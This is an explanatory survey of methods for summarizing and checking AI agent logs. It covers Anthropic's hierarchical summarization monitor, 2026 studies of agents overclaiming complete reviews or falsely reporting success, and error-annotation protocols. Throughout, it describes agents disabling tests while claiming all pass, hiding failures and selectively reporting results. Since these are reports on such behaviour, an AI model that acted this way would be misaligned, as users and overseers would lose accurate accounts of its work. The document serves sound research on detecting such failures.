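| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Do its own words support this? | Do tool results support this? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
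| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four combinations as agreement between behaviour and evidence, and the last four as mismatches. This grouping is questionable for coding agents. In the library upgrade, suppose the agent had commented after the last test run that the tests now passed. Its comment would count as support for the requirement that all tests pass, but the test report, with three tests skipped, would not. The system would label this "self grounded" and treat it as agreement. The system also can record that evidence for a requirement is missing, but not that evidence contradicts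 it. A software reviewer would want a warning in both situations.

The researchers ran the system on 548 logs of agents that answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA, and the logs came from three kinds of agent. In one alternative, a language model filled in the whole structured report at once, and the same narrator was then used. In another, a language model wrote the narrative straight from the log. All the methods used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

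The direct method produced nothing for 99 of the 548 logs (18%) after up to 20 attempts per log, in some cases because the log was too long for the model. Filling in the report all at once failed on 14 logs, and the staged system never failed.

To measure accuracy, a person built a reference report by hand for each of 32 logs, which came from 12 questions. The score is the share of requirements, added up over all steps, that a system's report represents correctly:

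score = requirements represented correctly ÷ requirements in the reference report

A requirement counts as wrong if there is any mistake in its status, evidence or label. The staged reports averaged 0.816. The reports that the model filled in all at once averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. The gap is partly due to the difficulty of completing such an intricate form in one step, because a model could understand a run well and still put the evidence in the wrong column. The staged system averaged only 0.644 on logs from one of the three agents.

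The ratings of the narratives are more relevant to readers. Each is the share of narratives that a person rated positively, counting "partially agree" as positive for faithfulness to the log.

| Quality | Staged system | Report filled in at once, same narrator | Straight from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the log | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 70% |
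| Clear and well written | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |

The table covers the 86 narratives that both a person and an automatic judge rated. Among all 89 that a person rated, 31% of the direct narratives were rated good overall. On the 26 logs where the direct method had produced a narrative, the staged system won 80 of 104 comparisons, tied 23 and lost one. There is little doubt that the staged system did better, but with only 12 questions, the size of its advantage is uncertain.

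The direct narratives contained the essential information more often than they were faithful to the log. This is dangerous because a reader who has only the summary can judge whether it seems complete but not whether it is true. The automatic judge gave much higher ratings than the person did, rating 83% of the direct narratives good overall. On the larger set of logs, it still rated the staged narratives higher overall, but rated the two kinds almost equally on essential information.

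The experiment does not show whether staging would help a stronger model. Flash-Lite is built for speed and low cost, and a frontier model might write a faithful narrative directly. The staged system also called the model at every step, whereas the direct method used one call for the whole log, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. A fairer comparison would let the direct method read the log several times and check its draft. The experiment also tested only questions with short answers. The system explains how the agent reached its answer but does not assess whether the answer is right, which would not be enough for someone deciding whether to accept a piece of software.

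### Summaries of summaries

When there are thousands of logs, there are too many summaries to read, even if each one is good. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this for its computer use feature, which lets the model Claude operate a computer. Anthropic wanted to find harms that appear only in aggregate. For example, one request to click a button on a website could be a routine software test, but thousands of these requests could be a scheme to defraud advertisers.

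The system first uses a language model to condense each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from the same user. It describes the types of use, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review. The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and any other clearly harmful behaviour. If a reviewer agrees that the usage looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

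Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-level summaries, written by the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research with room to improve. They found second-level summaries very reliable in practice but published no figures for them, and they note that these summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences.

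A completeness of 98% suits some purposes better than others. Among 300 interactions, about six would have an inadequate summary. The other 294 summaries still show that a user is running a click farm, but a single harmful act may be in one of the six. The second-level model does not receive the original interactions, so neither it nor any later level can find what the first-level summaries left out.

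The upgrade of 40 projects shows how this could happen. Suppose each first-level summary accurately reads "The agent upgraded the library, and the last test run had no failures." The second-level summary would then report 40 successful upgrades, with no sign in its input that the agent had disabled 120 tests. Its citations would lead to 40 summaries with the same omission, though a reviewer who opened one of the original logs could still find the disabled tests.

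First-level summarizers are most likely to drop details that look harmless in one log and matter only across many. If one dropped the routine-looking repository requests in the Hugging Face case, the second level, which is meant to find patterns across interactions, would have no trace of the message board. Anthropic's random sample offers some protection, but reviewers draw it only after a usage summary has raised suspicion.

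Some facts can bypass the first-level summarizer. Ordinary code can count skipped tests, changed files and unusual network requests in each log and attach the counts to the summary. The second-level model would then receive "3 tests skipped" 40 times, even if the first-level model never mentioned it. Code can count only what someone programmed it to count, so investigators need to search the original logs instead of the summaries to answer questions that come up later.

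## The agent's own account of its work

Unlike sensor data, a log includes the agent's own claims about its work, and a summarizer may repeat the false ones. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents' self-reports are wrong, some by studying real programming sessions and others by giving agents test tasks.

### How much a self-report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. They had both for 5,115 sessions. A language model split each final message into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A language model handled the rest, about half of the claims. Each claim could match at most one action, and the researchers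 then calculated:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matched ÷ all actions in the log)

The mean omission rate was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. This rate counts every unmentioned action, whether or not a reviewer needed to know about it.

Omission is high largely because reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Even if each claim matches a different action, omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A report with lower omission can also be worse. The invented log of the library upgrade has ten tool calls. The report "I disabled three tests, and the other 215 pass" refers to two of them, so its omission is 0.8. The report "I ran the tests, installed the new version and edited the code, and all tests pass" refers to four, so its omission is 0.6, but it leaves out the disabled tests,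 which the user most needs to know about.

The researchers also measured recoverability. They gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading or writing files, and compared the list with the log. The average F-score was 0.202. Length limits this score too, since a list with four correct entries for 59 actions would score only 0.13.

In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher. A brief report is therefore normal, and readers can infer little from it about the quality of the work.

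Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably measure how many claims were false. When they checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36%, while their model had accepted 67%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. One of the unsupported claims was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files for text but never run them.

### Claims of complete reviews

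In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for false claims that a program can check more easily. They asked agents to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Twelve models did each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

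A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each report with the list of unopened files. The table shows the results for five of the models and for all twelve.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
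|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues classify the reviews counted in the last two columns as misleading. The prompts asked agents to explain the scope of their review, so an agent that didn't mention a gap left out something the user requested. Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were still misleading.

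Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof-checking task, where the defects were hard to find. But their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or banned the use of sub-agents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the total number of misleading reviews still fell from 276 to 183. Delegation therefore helped because agents opened more files, not because they reported gaps more honestly.

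These rates should not be applied to ordinary work. The researchers used large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### False claims in real sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) returned to the SWE-chat sessions to learn what kinds of false claims agents make. They collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 claims, some in more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

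| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as established. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy using a check of the old one. |

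These shares are based only on claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so errors that are hard to notice may be more common than their shares in the table. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up a problem.

Most of these agents had done real work, and the false part of their reports was often a conclusion they drew from it. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". That line proved only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

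To estimate how common false claims are, the researchers compared each report in a separate sample of 435 with the log up to that point. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 contained more than one. SWE-chat covers developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the rate in companies may differ.

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report and compare them with the log, looking for the four kinds of error in the table. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With the general question, the model found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two methods also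 differed in procedure and output format, so the list of error types may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a developer who asks a model to check a self-report should probably tell it which kinds of error to look for.

### Reports on impossible tasks

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what agents report when they can't do what the user asked. In many of their tasks, a file was unreadable, a source was unavailable or a download failed. An agent could still report faithfully by admitting the failure or disclosing that it had used a substitute. A false completion report presented the original task as done. Of the 3,210 runs they collected from three small open models, 940 ended in false completion reports. They had repeated some runs to balance the data, so this proportion doesn't show how often agents would normally make false reports.

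In a separate test of two of the models, the wording of the instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction to the agent | False completion reports, Gemma 3 12B | False completion reports, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task and don't give up easily | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Report limitations honestly | 37.7% | 33.1% |

Xu and colleagues then added a probe, a small classifier that estimates the risk of a false report from the model's internal activity during a run. When the risk was high, the agent received a prompt to check its evidence. This lowered the rates to between 9.8% and 19.7%, depending on the model and the instruction.

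The probe ranked runs by risk better than two language models that read the logs, but it may have learned partly to recognize failing tasks rather than false reports about them. Every false report in the data came from an impossible task, while many of the faithful reports came from tasks that worked normally. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which most reviewers don't have.

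### Misreading, lost context or misrepresentation

When an agent's report is false, the model may have misread a result, lost access to it before writing the report, or had the right information but reported something else. A developer who wants to prevent more false reports needs to know which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

When an agent's first comment on a result is already wrong, the natural explanation is that the agent misread the result. This may explain "All clean". Smyth and colleagues describe agents that opened a proof containing a flawed step, restated the step as it should have been, and approved the proof. These agents seem to have described the proof they expected to find.

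An agent can lose context in a long run because its model can take in only a limited amount of text, and the software around the model may shorten or drop older steps. Smyth and colleagues checked that the files for each task would fit within every proprietary model's limit, and the largest set took up 76% of the smallest limit. Their size therefore doesn't explain why these agents left files unopened, although an agent could still have lost track of which ones it had opened.

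Delegation can also keep evidence from the main agent, which may see only a sub-agent's summary. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced a main claim in sub-agents' summaries of documents with a false one. On average, the 14 models they tested repeated the false claim in 40% of cases. A reviewer can check for lost context by reading the exact input the model received before it wrote its final message, but many logs don't include that input.

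Misrepresentation is most plausible when the agent's earlier words show that it had the right information. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, describes such a case from the InnovationEval benchmark. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs show that they knew they were doing it. The effect of the honesty instruction on Qwen3-8B suggests that the model could often recognize a failure it would otherwise have hidden, but the instruction may also have made it check its results more carefully.

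Asking an agent afterwards whether it said anything false is not a reliable test. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, treats false claims that the agent later admits as a minimum estimate of deliberate deception. But in 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted to a falsehood where an automatic checker had found none, and a second check confirmed a falsehood in only 795 of them.

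Agents can also understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents label each message with the current stage of the task, and checked the labels against the state of the system. Five of the models were least accurate in the middle of a task, where between 82% and 90% of their wrong labels named a stage that the task had already passed.

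Training could also bias reports toward success without any plan to mislead in a particular run. Smyth and colleagues suggest this may happen if graders reward reports that look complete, but they did not test the idea.

A log can prove that an agent's report is false, and a complete record of the model's inputs can show whether relevant information had dropped out of its context. But a log can seldom show whether the agent misread its results or misrepresented them, unless the agent wrote down what it had understood. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because intent can't be determined from a log. A summary should likewise say that a claim conflicts with the test report, not that the agent lied.

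### Labelling statements by source

A summarizer can guard against false claims without knowing what caused them, if it keeps track of where each statement comes from. Three labels cover most cases:

- **Observed result:** a tool's output, or a direct check of files or systems, supports the statement.
- **Agent's claim:** the statement rests only on the agent's words.
- **Inference:** the summarizer worked the statement out from other evidence.

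For the library upgrade, the labels might look like this:

| Statement | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent marked three tests "skip". | Observed result | Edit at 10:52 |
| In the last run, 215 tests passed and 3 did not run. | Observed result | Test report at 10:55 |
| All tests pass. | Agent's claim; conflicts with the test report | Final message at 11:10 |
| The three skipped tests would probably still fail. | Inference | They failed at 10:40, but the agent edited the code at 10:48 |

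The agent may have meant that every test that ran had passed, as some developers would. The user had asked for more than that, so the summary should give the test report first and then quote the agent's claim. The last statement needs its own label because nobody ran the three disabled tests after the edit at 10:48. A reviewer could check it by re-enabling them and running all 218 tests.

As this example suggests, the best evidence is usually a fresh check of the files or system the agent worked on. The tool results in the log rank second, and the agent's own account ranks third. Even a genuine result can concern the wrong thing, as in the SWE-chat example, where the health check was real but tested the old version of the service. Yang, He and colleagues therefore propose that a report should name the version and conditions of each check and state what remains unchecked.

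A program can't assign the labels from the type of log entry alone. A sub-agent's summary arrives as a tool result, but it is still a model's claim. An agent can also use a command to print "all tests pass", or filter a tool's output, as in the "All clean" case. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, therefore grades evidence by who recorded it. It treats a result reported by the agent's own process as the agent's claim, and ranks it below a record from a separate service that handles the tool calls and that the agent can't control.

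Removing the agent's words from the summarizer's input is not enough. The summarizer also has to compare the results with what the user asked for, and the summary needs to show any conflict. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five language models to distinguish false reports of success from true ones in customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.58 with the full log, 0.64 without the final message and 0.61 with all of the agent's words removed. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

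Advani also found some evidence in favour of independent checks. Agents falsely announced success in almost half of their failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Only the telecom tasks had such a check, so other differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

Nobody has yet shown that these labels lead reviewers to better decisions. In the closest test, Yang, Song and colleagues attached a "low reliability" label to false search results. The label made every model they tested less likely to repeat the false information, but did not solve the problem. The test used agents, and human reviewers may respond differently.

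### When the agent's words are the only evidence

Tool results rarely show why an agent did something. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of the Hugging Face case and related incidents, describes agents that shared a false belief that a scorer would read the record of their work. An investigator who read only their commands, and not their messages, would have missed this belief, which explained much of their behaviour.

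Recorded reasoning can also contain warnings that the final message leaves out. Yang, Song and colleagues found agents that questioned a tool's wrong answer in their reasoning, and sometimes mentioned the right one, but still gave the user the wrong answer without a warning. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate computer screens. The checker uses a condensed list of the agent's operations so that mistaken reasoning doesn't affect the result. That makes sense for deciding whether a task succeeded, but a summary built the same way would leave out the agent's doubts.

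However, the reasoning is often missing or brief. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning entries in only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions. Their median length was 40 characters, which suggests that they had been shortened. Reasoning can also be wrong. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the most false reports of success, and it often used its reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

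If the agent recorded a reason while it was working, that record is probably better evidence than its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their final reports resembled the plans rather than their actions (a correlation of 0.55). An explanation in a final report may therefore describe what the agent originally planned to do.

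When a summary attributes a recorded reason to the agent, it should also state whether anything else supports that reason. Suppose that at 10:52 the agent in the upgrade log had written that the three tests covered a feature the new version no longer had. The summary could read: "The agent wrote that the three tests cover a removed feature. The log does not show that it checked this." The user could look up the feature in the library's release notes before deciding whether to accept the work.

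## Finding and classifying errors by hand

A summary can be wrong even when the agent reported its work honestly. To find out how often a summarizer makes mistakes, people have to check each statement in its summaries against what happened. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a protocol for this, developed on summaries of basketball games. The protocol is slow, so its results are intended as a reference for judging faster methods.

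Evaluators more often ask people to rate a text's accuracy on a scale or to pick the more accurate of two texts. Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, doubts that these methods work well and adds that a rating does not show what kinds of error a text contains or how serious they are. A developer who learns that a summary scored 4 out of 7 still doesn't know whether to fix how the system reports times or how it reports test results.

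Other qualities of a text may influence its accuracy rating. In a data-to-text competition reported in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025), one program used only hand-written rules and came last for grammar and fluency. Human raters tended to rank it lower for accuracy than language-model raters did, and the organisers suggest its clumsy sentences may have been the reason. On one set of data, people also gave human-written texts lower marks for completeness than texts from five of the seven programs. The organisers suspect that ratings drift as the standard of the competing texts rises.

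### The protocol

Three people check each text independently. They highlight each factual error, correct or explain it, and assign it to one of six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Figures in digits or words | A first-half score of "59" that was really 46 |
| Name | People, places, teams and days of the week | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday |
| Word | Any other incorrect word | "out-scored" for the team with fewer points |
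| Context | Words that lead the reader to a false conclusion | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", straight after a sentence about a player on the opposing team |
| Not checkable | Statements that annotators cannot check, or not in a reasonable time | A player's average "on the season so far" |
| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | |

Thomas did score 15 points, but a reader would assume he scored them for the other team. The researchers had tried categories that were more linguistic, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

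Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates first had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (2022) explains that the threshold was no higher because some errors, such as saying that a team "dominated", may be a matter of opinion. Of 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed took the job.

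Each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a text of about 300 words and earned $8. With Amazon's fees, each text cost about $30, and it also took half an hour of a researcher's time. The researchers also tried five annotators per text, which cost much more and made little difference.

A researcher then merges the three versions and keeps the errors that at least two annotators marked. This can be difficult because a sentence may have several possible corrections. Suppose a text says "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", but Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could correct both numbers or only the name. The rule is to make the fewest corrections, so the name is the error. In a tie, names take priority, followed by numbers, words, context errors, other errors and uncheckable statements.

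Annotators don't always agree, even with the rule to mark as few errors as possible. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) includes a sentence about a nonexistent player called "Dwyane Dragic". Two annotators took it to be about Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, while the third took it to be about Lou Williams and marked nine. Seven is correct under the rule, but annotators can't easily check every possible correction to find the one with the fewest errors.

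### What the annotators found

Thomson and Reiter applied the protocol to 21 stories by three neural systems published between 2017 and 2020. The annotators found 418 errors, or roughly one in every 15 words:

| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Number | 184 |
| Name | 105 |
| Word | 80 |
| Context | 19 |
| Not checkable | 6 |
| Other | 3 |
| No majority for any category | 21 |

The three systems averaged 15.0, 20.3 and 20.9 errors per story, though each wrote about different games. Even the best story had seven errors (Reiter and Thomson, 2020, *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*). These figures are out of date, since language models have replaced such systems and make fewer errors.

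Thomson and Reiter also estimated what error rates users could tolerate. A published sports story would almost certainly need to average fewer than one error per story, and preferably no more than 0.1. Medical reports that support clinical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001 per text. These are informed guesses, and human writers may not meet them either. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023), annotators checked 40 human-written basketball reports and found 63 errors, or 1.58 per report, including one where the writer put 43 minutes instead of 34. The count excludes statements the annotators could not check.

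Proving that a system meets the clinical target would also be expensive. If annotators find no errors in *n* texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. They would therefore have to check about 3,000 texts without finding an error to show that the rate is below 0.001. At $30 a text, that would cost $90,000.

### Why annotators disagreed

The annotators' agreement on error types was 0.79, measured by Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares the agreement among several annotators with the agreement that chance would produce:

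κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of judgement pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if annotators picked categories at random but used each one as often as they really did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if 40% of pairs would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.79 means that about 87% actually agreed.

For 160 errors, two annotators agreed on the category and the third disagreed. In 103 of these cases, the third had not marked an error at all. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and found that most were real errors the third annotator had missed. Such errors are easy to miss because a wrong number looks just like a right one until somebody looks it up, and a 300-word story contains dozens of facts to look up.

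Later work supports this explanation. Thomson and colleagues used a larger set of 90 texts. They took 796 errors on which the three annotators had not fully agreed and showed them one at a time to four checkers. All four confirmed 88% of the errors, and in 88% of cases none of them thought that other people might reasonably disagree. People rarely disputed an error once it had been pointed out, so the hard part was finding it.

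A second annotator helps a lot. Individual annotators found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the final list, while any two together found more than 95%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the list contains only errors the annotators themselves found. The study of human-written reports provides a better test. The researchers planted 355 simple errors in the reports to keep the annotators alert, and 94% of these were found by at least two annotators. Subtle errors would probably be harder to find. Teams checking a good language model's summaries could also plant errors, since annotators who rarely see one may stop looking carefully.

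All three annotators agreed on 67% of the number errors but only 36% of the word errors. In one case, they disagreed about whether a team's "frontcourt" has two players or three. A glossary did not always help, because annotators who thought they knew a word might not look it up.

### Untrue in the world or not in the data

Annotators using the protocol mark statements that are false in the real world. They do not mark a true statement, even if nothing in the system's data supports it. For instance, when a basketball system correctly named a team's next opponent without having that information in its data, the statement did not count as an error.

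Thomson and Reiter had two main reasons for this choice. It allows useful inferences, such as that a Memphis Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis, which is nearly always true. It is also easier for annotators, who can use any source they trust and don't have to work out what the system knew. Thomson and colleagues add that some systems draw on many databases or even the whole internet, so nobody could list everything in their data.

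Annotators checking summaries of agent logs can mark either statements that are false about the environment (the files and systems the agent worked on) or statements that the log does not support. The reasons for checking against the environment are weaker here than the reasons for checking basketball summaries against real-world facts. Basketball results stay online for years, but a company may delete an agent's environment minutes after the run. A summarizer also often works from a single log, so its data is easy to specify. Inferences are still useful, but Thomson and colleagues themselves suggest adding words like "probably" in fields where safety matters.

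A lucky guess is also more dangerous in a summary of an agent's work. Suppose a summary says that the login page now works, but nobody tested it during the run. Even if the page does work, the reviewer has been given a guess as if it were a result, and the same summarizer may later write the same sentence about a broken page.

Checking only the log isn't enough either. In one of the coding sessions described earlier, an agent reported a new version of a service as healthy after a check that had tested the old one. A summary that repeated this might seem well supported by the log. It would be best to ask both questions wherever the environment still exists:

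| | True of the environment | Untrue of the environment | Environment gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the log** | Correct | The log is misleading | Accept, with an evidence link |
| **Not supported by the log** | Lucky guess | Plain error | Uncheckable claim |

A developer can fix plain errors and lucky guesses by improving the summarizer. If the log is misleading, the agent or its tools need better checks.

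### Categories for summaries of agent logs

The following proposed categories adapt Thomson and Reiter's scheme to agent logs. Nobody has tested them. They apply to summaries written by a system other than the agent, unlike the categories researchers have used for agents' self-reports.

| Proposed category | Closest original category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count or time | Number | "216 tests passed" when 215 did |
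| Wrong file or tool | Name | Naming a file that the agent only read as the one it edited |
| Wrong action word | Word | "repaired three tests" when the agent disabled them |
| Misleading context | Context | "The agent edited the code. The last test run had no failures." Three tests did not run. |
| Unsupported motive | Not checkable | "It disabled the tests because they were out of date" |
| Uncheckable claim | Not checkable | "The code is now easier to maintain" |

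Thomson and Reiter treat claims about players' worries as uncheckable. Claims about an agent's motives deserve their own category because an annotator can often check them against the log. A summary makes an error if it presents a reason that appears nowhere in the log, but not if it attributes to the agent a reason the agent wrote down.

It would also be useful to record whether a wrong number was copied or calculated. Thomson and Reiter found many errors of both kinds in 2021. In a log summary, "216 tests passed" is a copying error if the test report gives 215. "The agent fixed four tests" requires comparing two test runs, so an error there suggests that ordinary code should do the arithmetic.

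Annotators also need to know which words have exact meanings. The basketball systems often misused both "double-double", which has a strict definition, and "led", which does not. In summaries of agent logs, "deployed" and "deleted" have exact meanings, so an annotator can check them against the log. "Cleaned up" and "improved" are vaguer, so the instructions would have to define what counts as an error.

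### Omissions and severity

The protocol does not cover omissions. Thomson and colleagues point out that a 300-word text has to leave out most of the thousands of data points behind it, and they treat the choice of what to include as content selection, not accuracy. But when a reviewer is deciding whether to accept an agent's work, a missing fact can do as much harm as a false one.

The Pyramid method, an older way to evaluate summaries, measures how much of the expected content a summary includes. Annotators compare several human-written summaries of the same material and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. They then check how much of this weighted content appears in a new summary. As Thomson and Reiter note, the method does not look for mistakes in unexpected content, so it complements their protocol.

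Agent logs rarely come with human summaries, but a simpler version would work. Three people could each read the log and list the facts a reviewer needs. A fact on all three lists would have a weight of 3. The three people should make their lists before they see the summary, because a fluent summary can make its selection of facts seem natural.

Each error and omission also needs a severity. Thomson and colleagues suggest this extension and cite a study of medical summaries that divided errors into critical and non-critical. The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its severity. If a basketball player had nine rebounds, "ten" can be worse than "eight", though both are off by one, because ten counts towards a double-double. Reporting no failing tests when there was one is worse than reporting 40 when there were 41. For agent logs, it is sensible to call an error critical if it could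 change the reviewer's decision.

### A faulty summary of the library upgrade

Suppose a summarizer writes this about the invented upgrade log:

> After four attempts, at 10:05 the agent installed the library. It fixed the six failing tests, and all 218 tests pass.

An annotator using the proposed scheme would mark three errors.

| Words | Category | Correction | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10:05" | Wrong count or time | 10:19 | Minor |
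| "fixed the six failing tests" | Wrong action word | fixed three of the six failing tests and disabled the other three | Critical |
| "all 218 tests pass" | Wrong count or time | 215 tests passed and three did not run | Critical |

The first is the same kind of mistake as BT-45's "After 6 attempts, at 14:17", since 10:05 is when the attempts began.

The second could also count as a number error, because changing it to "It fixed three of the six failing tests" also takes only one correction. The agent probably did fix three, through the upgrade or its edits. Thomson and Reiter's order of priority puts numbers before words, so an annotator would choose this correction. The corrected sentence would then be accurate but would not mention that the agent had disabled the other three tests. For agent logs, action words should therefore come first.

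The third statement is false for the last test run. If someone re-enabled the three tests and all 218 passed, the statement would be a lucky guess about the code, but the log would still not support it.

To measure the omissions, suppose that three people had listed these facts beforehand. The weights are invented.

| Expected fact | Weight | In the faulty summary? | After the three corrections? |
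|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installed the new library | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| It disabled three tests | 3 | No | Yes |
| In the last run, 215 tests passed and three did not run | 3 | No | Yes |
| The user had asked it not to change the tests | 2 | No | No |
| It reported that all tests pass | 2 | No | No |
| The three tests had failed the last time they ran | 1 | No | No |

The faulty summary covers 3 of 14 points, or 21%. Correcting all three errors raises this to 9 points, or 64%, but the reader still doesn't learn that the agent broke the user's instruction. This omission is critical because some users would accept disabled tests if they had not forbidden them. A team that counted only accuracy errors would give the corrected summary a perfect score.

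### Other versions of the scheme

Thomson and colleagues also tried the protocol on baseball reports, German basketball reports and descriptions of Wikipedia tables. Most of the categories worked for these texts too. For the tables, they separated date errors from other name errors because dates were much more common there. They suggest adding similar categories for other fields, such as one for incorrect medications in medical reports.

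Thomson and Reiter (2022) describe error classification schemes from related fields. One, for simplified texts, labels information as inserted, deleted or substituted and records how severe each change is. It covers omissions and errors in one pass, which is practical when an annotator can compare the original and simplified texts side by side, but would be much harder with a log as long as a novel.

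Another scheme, Scarecrow, has ten people annotate each paragraph of a language model's continuation of a prompt. It covers a wide range of problems, including grammar mistakes and passages that would require a reader to look something up. In all categories but one, two or more annotators reported the same error less than half the time. Basketball facts are easier to agree on. Among the proposed categories for agent logs, misleading context and unsupported motive are the most likely to cause such disagreement, so a team should test these two on a few logs before relying on their error counts.

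### Can other people repeat the results?

Thomson and Reiter ran their protocol three times between July 2020 and March 2021, with the same three annotators and the same systems but different games. The average number of errors per text hardly changed, at 19.62, 20.56 and 20.73. Rarer types of error varied proportionally more. Context errors averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.27 per text, and uncheckable statements rose from 0.19 to 0.85 and then 1.27. The researchers had clarified the instructions for uncheckable statements between runs, which may explain part of the rise.

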